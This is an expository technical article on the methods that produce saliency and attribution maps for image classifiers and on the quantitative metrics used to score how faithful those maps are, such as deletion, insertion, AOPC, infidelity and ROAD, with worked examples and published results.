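# Quantitative metrics for saliency and attribution maps, and why good-looking maps often score poorly

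## What attribution maps are and what a score should measure

An attribution map is an array of numbers, one for each feature of an input, estimating how much each feature mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. For an image the features are usually pixels, and for a text they are tokens (words or pieces of words). People mostly view the array as a heatmap laid over the input, and many papers call it a saliency map or sensitivity map. The algorithm that computes it is an attribution method. Researchers have published dozens of these methods, which often give visibly different maps for the same prediction, and have proposed numerical scores for judging the maps. Some of the maps that look clearest to a person score badly, occasionally no better than random numbers. Whether the maps or the scores are at fault depends on what each score measures.

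An image classifier, nowadays usually a neural network, takes an image $x$ and computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ it can recognize, such as "boat", "horse" or "train". It predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution map for an image and a class gives each pixel a number, which should be high for the pixels that raised that class's score. For a photograph of a sailing boat, 227 pixels on each side, the map for "boat" has 51,529 numbers. Most methods explain the raw class score, although classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities. The probability of "boat" is harder to explain directly because it can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

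### The main attribution methods

The simplest method uses the gradient, meaning the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

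$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, the map uses the largest value among each pixel's three colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one pass of backpropagation, which computes gradients by working back from the output to the input. Gradient maps look noisy, with bright specks all over the picture that cluster loosely around the object.

A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes in the input, which can be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model with a single feature, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, all of it due to that feature. But because of an effect called saturation, the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$, and the gradient there is only 0.034.

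Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. The argument for this method is that in a linear model without a constant term, the products add up exactly to the score. On photographs, the multiplication also makes the picture itself visible in the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noted in *SmoothGrad* that the result looks simpler and sharper, but that the sharpness may come from the photograph. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background always gets zero attribution, however much the model relied on it.

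Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. It starts from a reference image $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", often plain black, and moves in a straight line to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example this gives 0.993, the full change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) derives the method from two requirements. Under Sensitivity, if the input and the reference differ in only one feature but get different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero value. Under Implementation Invariance, two networks that compute the same function must get identical maps. The numbers in the map also sum to the difference between the scores for the input and the reference. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$,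 the maps tend to show the structure of the photograph, as gradient times input maps do.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at units that output zero, and Guided Backpropagation also discards negative gradients at the other units. The maps look like clean line drawings of the object, but their appearance depends more on the photograph than on the network's decision.

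SmoothGrad starts from the observation that gradients fluctuate sharply between images no person could tell apart. It adds random noise to the input $n$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M$ is any gradient-based map. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range and saw little visible change beyond 50 copies. The resulting gradient map is less grainy.

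Two variants of SmoothGrad matter for the scores. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the noisy copies. When a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, its average is near zero, so plain signed SmoothGrad gives the pixel a value near zero while both variants rate it highly. The variants give such a pixel similar values because the mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean. According to Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, the squared version was not in the original publication but was the default in its open-source code, so two people who report "SmoothGrad" results may have computed different things.

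Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced, works inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. That layer produces a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive part:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

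$Z$ is the number of grid positions. The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so after enlargement the map is a smooth blob.

Other methods need no gradients and query the model on altered images. Occlusion slides a grey patch, or some other filler, across the image and records $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\text{patch}})$ at each position. LIME hides random combinations of regions, then fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The fitted coefficients are the map. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added to the features already present, taken over every possible order of adding them. The exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so SHAP approximates it for images. RISE averages many random masks, each weighted by the score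 the model gives the masked image. All these maps are about as coarse as the patches or masks used to make them.

How a map is plotted also matters. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels can make the rest of a gradient map almost black unless one caps their values, for instance at the 99th percentile. They also got clearer maps for everyday photographs by ignoring the gradient's sign, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background produce gradients of opposite sign, though the ball matters equally in both.

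### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An attribution map can be judged by its faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness. Faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what the model used, plausibility is how convincing people find it, and usefulness is how much it improves a person's performance at a stated task. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier papers had often conflated. Some papers use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, while *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for the measurements that try to capture faithfulness.

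A classifier can label boats correctly by relying on the water around them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in different parts of the image and passes the summary to a linear model. Both did well on boats, with average precision of 77 percent for the network and 71 percent for the older model. But the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water in the lower part of the picture, and boats that hid the water or the horizon counted as evidence against "boat". It predicted "aeroplane" for a photograph of a shipwreck on land, whereas the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat" in the network.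 *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the same kind of shortcut for trains, which the classifier recognised by the rails.

Much of this evidence comes from heatmaps made with an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation, so using it to judge attribution maps could be circular. The shipwreck example reduces this concern, because the prediction itself went wrong once the water was missing. The evidence is stronger for horses, which the same classifier recognised partly by a copyright watermark present in about a fifth of the horse photographs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier predicted "horse".

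A map for the Fisher vector classifier that neatly outlined the boat would be highly plausible but wrong. A faithful map would show a bright band of water, with negative values on the boat itself, and most people would take it for a malfunction. The same neat outline would be roughly right for the deep network's prediction, so a viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether it is faithful.

A map's usefulness depends on the task. Someone deciding whether to run the classifier on photographs of ships in dry dock needs the map of the water, because the outline would mislead them. Someone who only wants to find the boat is better off with the outline, whatever the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more extreme example, an imaginary text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking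 highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any map greatly simplifies a complicated function, so there is always an input on which it fails. What matters in practice is how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### Why there is no correct map to compare with

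Researchers usually can't measure faithfulness by comparing each map with the correct one, because they don't have the correct one. Hooker and colleagues point out that if researchers knew what was important to the model, they would not need to estimate it. People can't supply the correct map by marking the image either. They would mark the boat because it ought to matter, so the comparison would measure plausibility instead.

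A deeper difficulty is that even a completely transparent model can have more than one correct attribution map. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients attributes half the output to each feature when the reference is $(0, 0)$, but all of it to $x_2$ when the reference is $(1, 0)$, because only $x_2$ has changed. Both are correct decompositions, but of different comparisons. A method can therefore satisfy attractive axioms and still leave open which map a user should want. The example also shows a limit of the format, since one number per feature cannot express that the two features work only in combination.

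For several years researchers judged maps mainly by eye. Simonyan and colleagues expected the influential pixels to match the location of the object, and entered their maps in an object-localisation contest. *Striving for Simplicity* recommended Guided Backpropagation partly because its pictures were cleaner than those of an earlier technique. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they inspected a random sample of 200 images. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background, and whether, in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" concentrated on the monkey. The background check would penalise a correct map for a classifier that relies on water around the object. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledged that the scattered specks in a gradient map might accurately describe the network. *Grad-CAM* tested whether its maps helped untrained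 users pick the stronger of two networks, but that measures how useful a map is rather than how accurately it describes the network.

### Maps made without the model

An edge detector is a classical image filter that highlights sharp changes in brightness and has no access to the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the detector's output with several attribution maps and found some of them strikingly similar. Edges often coincide with the parts of an object that a person thinks relevant, so a viewer who already knows the answer is "boat" readily accepts an outline of the boat as the reason for that answer.

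Maps like this serve as model-independent baselines. Hooker and colleagues used two: a random choice of pixels, and the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. Nielsen and colleagues used random noise in place of a map. Many tests alter the image, and almost any alteration harms the prediction, so a fall in accuracy is informative only if it exceeds the fall that random pixels cause. The edge baseline helps identify methods that do little more than trace the edges in the image.

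A faithful map should score better than both a random map and an edge map, but the random map is the safer baseline. A classifier may really depend on the outlines of objects, as the deep network did with boats, and then an edge map will be partly right by luck. Scoring below a random map is therefore much stronger evidence that an attribution map is unfaithful than scoring below an edge map.

### The families of scores

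Researchers have looked for indirect evidence that a map is good, and their scores fall into these families:

- Pixel removal: delete or restore pixels in the order the map ranks them, and track the model's confidence.
- Retraining: delete the highest-rated pixels from every image, train a new model and measure its accuracy.
- Randomisation: scramble the model's weights or its training labels, and check that the map changes.
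- Localisation: measure how far the map falls inside the region that people marked as the object.
- Compactness: measure how few pixels carry most of the map's total.
- Stability: change the input slightly, and measure how much the map moves.
- Planted causes: build a known reason into the data or the model, and check whether the map finds it.
- Human tasks: measure whether people do a stated job better with the map than without it.

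## Removing pixels in order of importance

The usual numerical test of an attribution map removes pixels from the image in the order the map ranks them and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, removing its highest-ranked pixels should lower confidence more than removing the same number of pixels elsewhere. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) preferred such tests to comparisons with human-drawn boxes because nobody has to mark the object by hand.

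### The procedure

For one image and one map, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record its confidence in the predicted class.
2. Sort the pixels by their value in the map, from highest to lowest.
3. Replace the first batch of pixels with something uninformative, such as black, grey or random colours.
4. Run the model again and record its confidence in the same class, even if another class has overtaken it.
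5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next batch, leaving the earlier batches erased, until a chosen share of the image has gone.
6. Plot confidence against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under or over the curve.

The score depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map with a few bright spots and a map with gentle gradations get the same score if they rank the pixels in the same order, even though they look very different.

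A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time would take 50,176 further runs of the model. Removing 224 at a time takes 224 runs. Many researchers instead remove square patches or irregular regions, and rank each region by combining the map's values inside it. The colour that replaces the removed pixels can also change which map scores best.

Pixels can be removed most relevant first (MoRF) or least relevant first (LeRF). A faithful map should produce a steep early fall under MoRF and a long flat stretch under LeRF.

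### AOPC, deletion and insertion

Write $f(x)$ for the model's confidence in the class, $x^{(0)}$ for the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ of $L$ removal steps. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in confidence:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big) \right\rangle$$

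The angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. Under MoRF, a higher AOPC is better. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applies the same formula to the LeRF order, where a lower value is better.

The deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues is the area under the MoRF curve, so lower is better. With equal steps and the trapezoid rule, it is

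$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

Deletion removes every pixel, whereas AOPC can stop after any number of steps. If AOPC also removes every pixel, it approximately equals the initial confidence minus the deletion score, so the two metrics rank maps of any one image almost identically.

The insertion score starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-rated pixels first. It uses the same formula, applied to the partly restored images instead of the partly erased ones, and higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues blacked out pixels for deletion but started from a blurred image for insertion, partly because the classifier might label an oval patch of pixels on a plain background as a balloon.

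If insertion and LeRF fill in missing pixels the same way, they are the same test run in opposite directions. Removing the least relevant 70 percent of the pixels produces the same image as restoring the most relevant 30 percent. Deletion measures how much the model's output depends on the top pixels, while insertion measures how close those pixels come to being sufficient on their own.

### A worked example

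Suppose a photograph consists of four equal regions that contribute 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 to a confidence of 0.90, and that these contributions add up. Map A ranks the regions correctly. Map B ranks the second region highest, followed by the third, the first and the fourth.

Removing regions in map A's order takes the confidence from 0.90 to 0.45, 0.20, 0.05 and finally 0. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the deletion score is

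$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) = 0.2875$$

Removing pixels in map B's order gives confidences of 0.90, 0.65, 0.50, 0.05 and 0, and a deletion score of 0.4125. Map A's drops from the starting confidence are 0, 0.45, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, which add up to 2.90. Dividing by $L + 1 = 5$ gives an AOPC of 0.58.

| Score | Better value | Map A | Map B | Average of all possible orders |
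|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | lower | 0.2875 | 0.4125 | 0.45 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.6125 | 0.4875 | 0.45 |
| AOPC, MoRF | higher | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| AOPC, LeRF | lower | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Map B is only a little better than a random order because it ranks the most important region third. A deletion score of 0.4125 would be hard to interpret without the last column.

The deletion and insertion scores sum to 0.90 for both maps, so the second score adds no information here. This follows from the assumption that contributions add up, which real networks often violate. For example, a photograph might have two identical boats, one in each half, either of which is enough for a confidence of 0.90. Removing one half leaves the confidence unchanged, and removing the other as well takes it to 0. Deletion and insertion both score 0.675, which is good for insertion and bad for deletion.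 If the model needed both halves, both scores would be 0.225. No map could do better in either case, since the two halves matter equally. The raw scores therefore depend on the model and the image as well as the map, and are only useful for comparing maps of the same predictions.

Redundancy like this occurs in ordinary photographs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces *SEAMS*, a method that looks for pixels that are sufficient for the prediction. When a picture contains several objects of the same class, *SEAMS* does not have to mark them all, whereas a method based on sensitivity highlights every one. The maps differ even for the same model because one shows which pixels are enough for the prediction and the other shows which pixels the prediction is sensitive to.

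### Scores that do not follow the ranking step by step

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, reduced the test to a single comparison. They multiplied the image by the map, pixel by pixel, so that low-rated areas faded to black, and ran the model once on the result. Let $Y_i$ be the confidence on intact image $i$ and $O_i$ the confidence on the masked version. Over $N$ images,

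$$\text{Average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{Increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a drop of 50 percent. The second score is the percentage of images on which confidence rose, for instance because the mask hid a distracting background. A low drop and a high percentage of increases are good.

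Grad-CAM++ changes the weights in Grad-CAM so that the map covers more of an object, or several objects of the same class. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it had an average drop of 36.84 percent against 46.56 for Grad-CAM, and confidence rose on 17.05 percent of images against 13.42. On PASCAL VOC 2007 it also had the smaller drop, 19.53 percent against 28.54, but Grad-CAM had more increases, 21.43 percent against 18.96. Unlike deletion, these scores depend on the map's values, because the map's brightness at each pixel determines how much of that pixel stays visible. A map that leaves most of the picture visible will therefore have a small drop almost automatically. Fake-CAM, a deliberately uninformative method in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), had a drop of 0.15 percent.

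Faithfulness correlation dispenses with the ranking. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, remove random sets of pixels, all of the same size $n$, each time starting again from the intact image. They then calculate the correlation between the sum of the map's values in the set and the resulting fall in confidence:

$$\operatorname*{corr}_{|S| = n}\left(\sum_{i \in S} M_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

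Here $M_i$ is the map's value for pixel $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced. An image has too many possible sets of pixels to try them all, so the result is an estimate, which Bhatt and colleagues warn may be inaccurate. Tomsett and colleagues used an earlier version, by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which removes one pixel at a time, and sampled 100 pixels per image to limit computation.

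In the four-region example, suppose each map gives its regions the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in its own order. The correlation is 0.98 for map A and 0.23 for map B. Map A's correlation is below 1 because its evenly spaced values do not match the true contributions. Deletion and insertion cannot detect this mistake.

Infidelity is stricter still, since the map has to predict the size of each change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as an average squared error:

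$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(I^\top M - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

$I$ is a random change to the image, and lower infidelity is better. If map A lists the exact contributions of the four regions and the test removes one region at a time, the map's infidelity is 0. Doubling every value in the map leaves the ranking and the correlation unchanged but raises infidelity to 0.0725.

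The researcher must choose the distribution of $I$, and Yeh and colleagues proved that this choice determines which map is best. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single pixels, occlusion maps for setting single pixels to zero, and Shapley values for a particular distribution over sets of pixels. If the only change is replacing the whole image with a reference image, any map whose values sum to the total change in confidence gets a perfect score, including Integrated Gradients and a random map rescaled to the right sum.

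Yeh and colleagues preferred to remove square patches from photographs, because removing scattered pixels destroys little information while their neighbours are still visible. With patches removed, infidelity on ImageNet was 0.25 for gradient maps, 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.15 for Guided Backpropagation, after multiplying each map by the image. Their own map, which minimises infidelity, scored 0.04. Guided Backpropagation's good score is awkward because its maps mostly reflect the photograph. Its advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where it and the gradient both scored 15.99.

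Much of the difference between the scores comes from different interpretations of the map. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes each score by the altered inputs it uses, the model responses it counts as favourable, and how it combines them. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test the map as a prediction of how confidence will change. AOPC tests whether the model needs the highest-rated pixels, while insertion tests whether those pixels are enough.

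Shanklin and colleagues also analyze two scores for text that illustrate the last distinction. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence after deleting the selected words, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. For the top two regions in the example, comprehensiveness is 0.70 for map A and 0.40 for map B, and sufficiency is 0.20 and 0.50. Shanklin and colleagues argue that nothing in an attribution map determines which claim it should be taken to support, so the right score depends on the map's intended use. This is a good reason to treat the scores as measurements of different quantities, though a map that fails under every interpretation is still faulty.

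### Early comparisons

Samek and colleagues used AOPC to compare gradient maps with maps from deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation. Deconvolution works backwards through the network much as the gradient does, but at each ReLU unit it passes on only positive signals, whether or not the unit was active. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to their contributions. This keeps the total roughly constant from layer to layer.

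They took 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, which is part of ImageNet and mostly shows objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked patches, one after another, with random colours, which erased 15.7 percent of the image. They repeated the process 10 times to even out the effect of the random colours, and they included a random ranking as a baseline.

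Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random ranking. Gradient maps did worst, falling below random on SUN397. On MIT Places, with the same classifier, they started out better than random. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the classifier's training on MIT Places, which made its gradients less meaningful for SUN397 images because they lie further from the training data.

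They also acknowledged that gradients address a slightly different problem, because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while the test overwrites whole patches with noise. The poor result is therefore good evidence against using gradient maps to find the regions a prediction depends on, but weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe the model's response to small changes. All five researchers had also helped invent the winning method, which is another reason for caution. They replied that the test does not use the conservation rule that method is based on. This is true, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

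The margin over the random ranking was much larger on ILSVRC2012 than on the scenes. A cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere, so removing pixels at random does nearly as much harm as removing them in order of importance. AOPC also rose with accuracy as a network trained on CIFAR-10, so it partly reflects the quality of the network.

Samek and colleagues measured the complexity of the heatmaps separately, reasoning that a good map highlights the relevant regions and little else. They used the size of the compressed image file, since noise compresses badly. On ILSVRC2012, the average PNG file was 177 kilobytes for gradient maps, 164 for deconvolution and 154 for layer-wise relevance propagation, and the JPEG files were 22, 18 and 13 kilobytes. Layer-wise relevance propagation also had the lowest image entropy, another measure of disorder. In this comparison, the cleaner-looking maps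 also scored better on removal. But file size doesn't depend on how well a map reflects the model, so a map with a single bright dot in a corner would have scored better than all three methods.

Three years later, Petsiuk and colleagues used deletion and insertion to test their own method, RISE. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the scores were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
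|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |

The two scores rank the methods in the same order. However, RISE makes its maps by random masking, which closely resembles the test. The comparison also had no random or edge-detector baseline, so we can't tell how much of each score a map could get just by highlighting a plausible blob in the middle of the photograph.

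### How researchers use the scores now

Deletion and insertion are still the standard pair of metrics in 2026. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used them on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, each divided into 50 irregular regions. These are some of the results for a vision-transformer version of CLIP. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and a vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches.

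| Method | Insertion | Deletion | μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.4404 | 0.4783 | 0.1881 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4213 | 0.5012 | 0.1887 |
| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.3161 | 0.1509 |
| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1388 | 0.1743 |
| PhaseWin | 0.7990 | 0.1625 | 0.1717 |

Greedy search ranks regions by repeatedly adding the one that most improves a combination of the insertion and deletion responses. It scores best because it directly optimises what the test measures. PhaseWin, a faster approximation, needed an average of 872 model runs per image, compared with 1,736 for greedy search.

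The two gradient methods have deletion scores above their insertion scores. If both tests filled in missing pixels the same way, reversing a ranking swaps its two scores, so reversing these methods' rankings would have improved both. By this standard, their ranking of regions was apparently worse than useless for this model. Yet the same two methods have the highest μ-fidelity, a form of faithfulness correlation. On a convolutional version of CLIP, IGOS++ likewise had the lowest insertion score, 0.2871, and the highest μ-fidelity, 0.2219.

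Researchers disagree about whether deletion or insertion deserves more weight. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts from an image unlike any photograph. The same paper found that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. When its own method used a finer grid, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090 but insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which explains how models recognise actions in video, considers the idealised case of perfectly faithful maps that mark each pixel as important or not. It proves that larger marked areas get higher insertion scores, while their size does not affect deletion scores. This argument favours the paper's own method, which led on most deletion comparisons but not on insertion, though the earlier grid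 experiment is consistent with it.

In medical images, the preference for deletion over insertion can reverse. *GRAPE* (2026) tested maps on 200 chest X-rays of patients with active tuberculosis and reported deletion scores above 0.92 for models that stayed confident until almost all the pixels were removed. That leaves little room to separate good maps from bad ones, and the paper treats insertion as more informative for these images.

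In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which reports results on 200 bird photographs, methods ranked differently on deletion and insertion. Grad-CAM had the best deletion score, 9.1 percent, but several methods beat its insertion score of 80.3 percent. B-cos ViT, a transformer designed to produce its own explanations, came second on deletion with 14.7 percent and last on insertion with 36.9 percent. The paper divides each score by the model's confidence on the full image, which would raise map A's deletion score in the four-region example from 0.2875 to 0.32. This removes the advantage of a model that starts out less confident, but other differences between the networks remain.

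The details of the test also vary between papers, and because they affect the numbers, scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *GRAPE* replaces deleted pixels with the average colour but begins insertion from a blurred image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses the average colour for both, and reports insertion scores of 64.9 and 66.3 percent on two vision transformers, with 95 percent confidence intervals. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to breast MRI scans after converting each map into scores for whole patches.

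Some papers report several kinds of score. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) reports average drop and increase in confidence as well as deletion and insertion. Its method, ADAPT-CAM, had a deletion score of 0.104 on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, compared with 0.315 for the best competing method. *H-Sets* (2026) reports both faithfulness correlation and a removal test called ROAD, which fills in missing pixels differently.

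*DeepFaith* (2025) reports ten scores for a system that learns to produce attribution maps and whose training objective includes a correlation score. In one task with a simple network, the system reached a faithfulness correlation of 0.961, while LIME reached 0.186 and Integrated Gradients 0.142. Its insertion score was also the best, at 0.723 against 0.547 for LIME. But on deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.551, worse than LIME's 0.479 and Integrated Gradients' 0.492.

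## Weaknesses of pixel removal

Pixel removal has three main weaknesses. A half-erased photograph is unlike the training images, so the model's confidence may fall just because the image is strange. Deletion and insertion use only a map's ranking of pixels by importance. And a method can get an excellent score without explaining much, either by exploiting the formula or by training on the score. Researchers have proposed fixes for all three, with mixed success.

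### Replacement values and out-of-distribution inputs

Blacking out part of a photograph creates an out-of-distribution input, and neural networks are often unreliable on such inputs. The model's confidence may therefore fall because the image is unusual, and not because the model has lost evidence, as a removal test assumes.

*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) examines how far the altered images depart from normal ones. The study ran deletion and insertion on 100 bird photographs, then projected the network's internal representations of the altered images and of 500 intact photographs onto a plane. With 40 percent of the image blacked out, the representations were already far from the intact ones. Those of blurred images also moved away, but less far. Because a two-dimensional projection distorts distances, this shows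 that the altered images are unusual for the network, but not how much of the fall in confidence results from their being unusual.

If strangeness lowered confidence equally for every map, comparisons between maps would still be fair. However, a map of scattered specks produces a peppered photograph and a map with one blob produces a photograph with a hole, and a network may cope with one much better than with the other. The choice of filling therefore matters, and every option has a drawback:

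- Black leaves hard outlines, and a black patch can itself count as evidence for some class.
- The average colour contrasts less with most photographs, but the patch is still flat and easy to see.
- A blurred copy looks more natural but keeps the coarse shapes and colours, so it removes only part of the evidence.
- Imputed pixels, estimated from their surroundings, hide the damage best, but a good estimate can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove.

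Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, tried the first three fillings on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with a vision transformer. These are the results for three of the methods they compared. TIS rates image patches by giving the transformer only some of them at a time.

| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion, average colour | Deletion, blur | Insertion, black | Insertion, average colour | Insertion, blur |
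|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2542 | 0.2802 | 0.3230 | 0.4562 | 0.4881 | 0.5503 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1555 | 0.1751 | 0.2266 | 0.5063 | 0.5429 | 0.6139 |
| TIS | 0.1205 | 0.1331 | 0.1725 | 0.5976 | 0.6283 | 0.6884 |

Filling the removed pixels with a blurred image instead of black raises both scores for every method, because more of the picture remains. The choice of filling hardly affects the deletion ranking, where only two adjacent entries out of ten swap places. Comparing scores across different fillings is misleading, though. TIS with a blurred filling looks worse than Integrated Gradients with a black one, although TIS scores better when both methods use the same filling.

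### How ROAD fills in pixels

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem with fixed fillings. The outline of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object but leaves a hole on the same side, so the answer is still visible.

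This leak can be measured by training a network on the masks alone, with no picture content. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached almost 80 percent accuracy for one attribution method, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. The leak is most harmful in tests that retrain the model, because the new model can learn to predict the class from the outlines.

Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the outlines harder to find. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours twice the weight of the four diagonal ones:

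$$x = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{direct}} x_n \;+\; \frac{1}{12}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{diagonal}} x_n$$

Each sum adds up the values of the four neighbours of that kind.

If a neighbour is missing too, its value is another unknown, and the computer solves all the equations together. For example, suppose a vertical edge has brightness 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, and two adjacent pixels are removed, $p$ just left of the edge and $q$ just right of it. The equations are $p = 0.267 + q/6$ and $q = 0.567 + p/6$, so $p = 0.37$ and $q = 0.63$. Filling in these values turns the sharp edge into a gentle slope. ROAD then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

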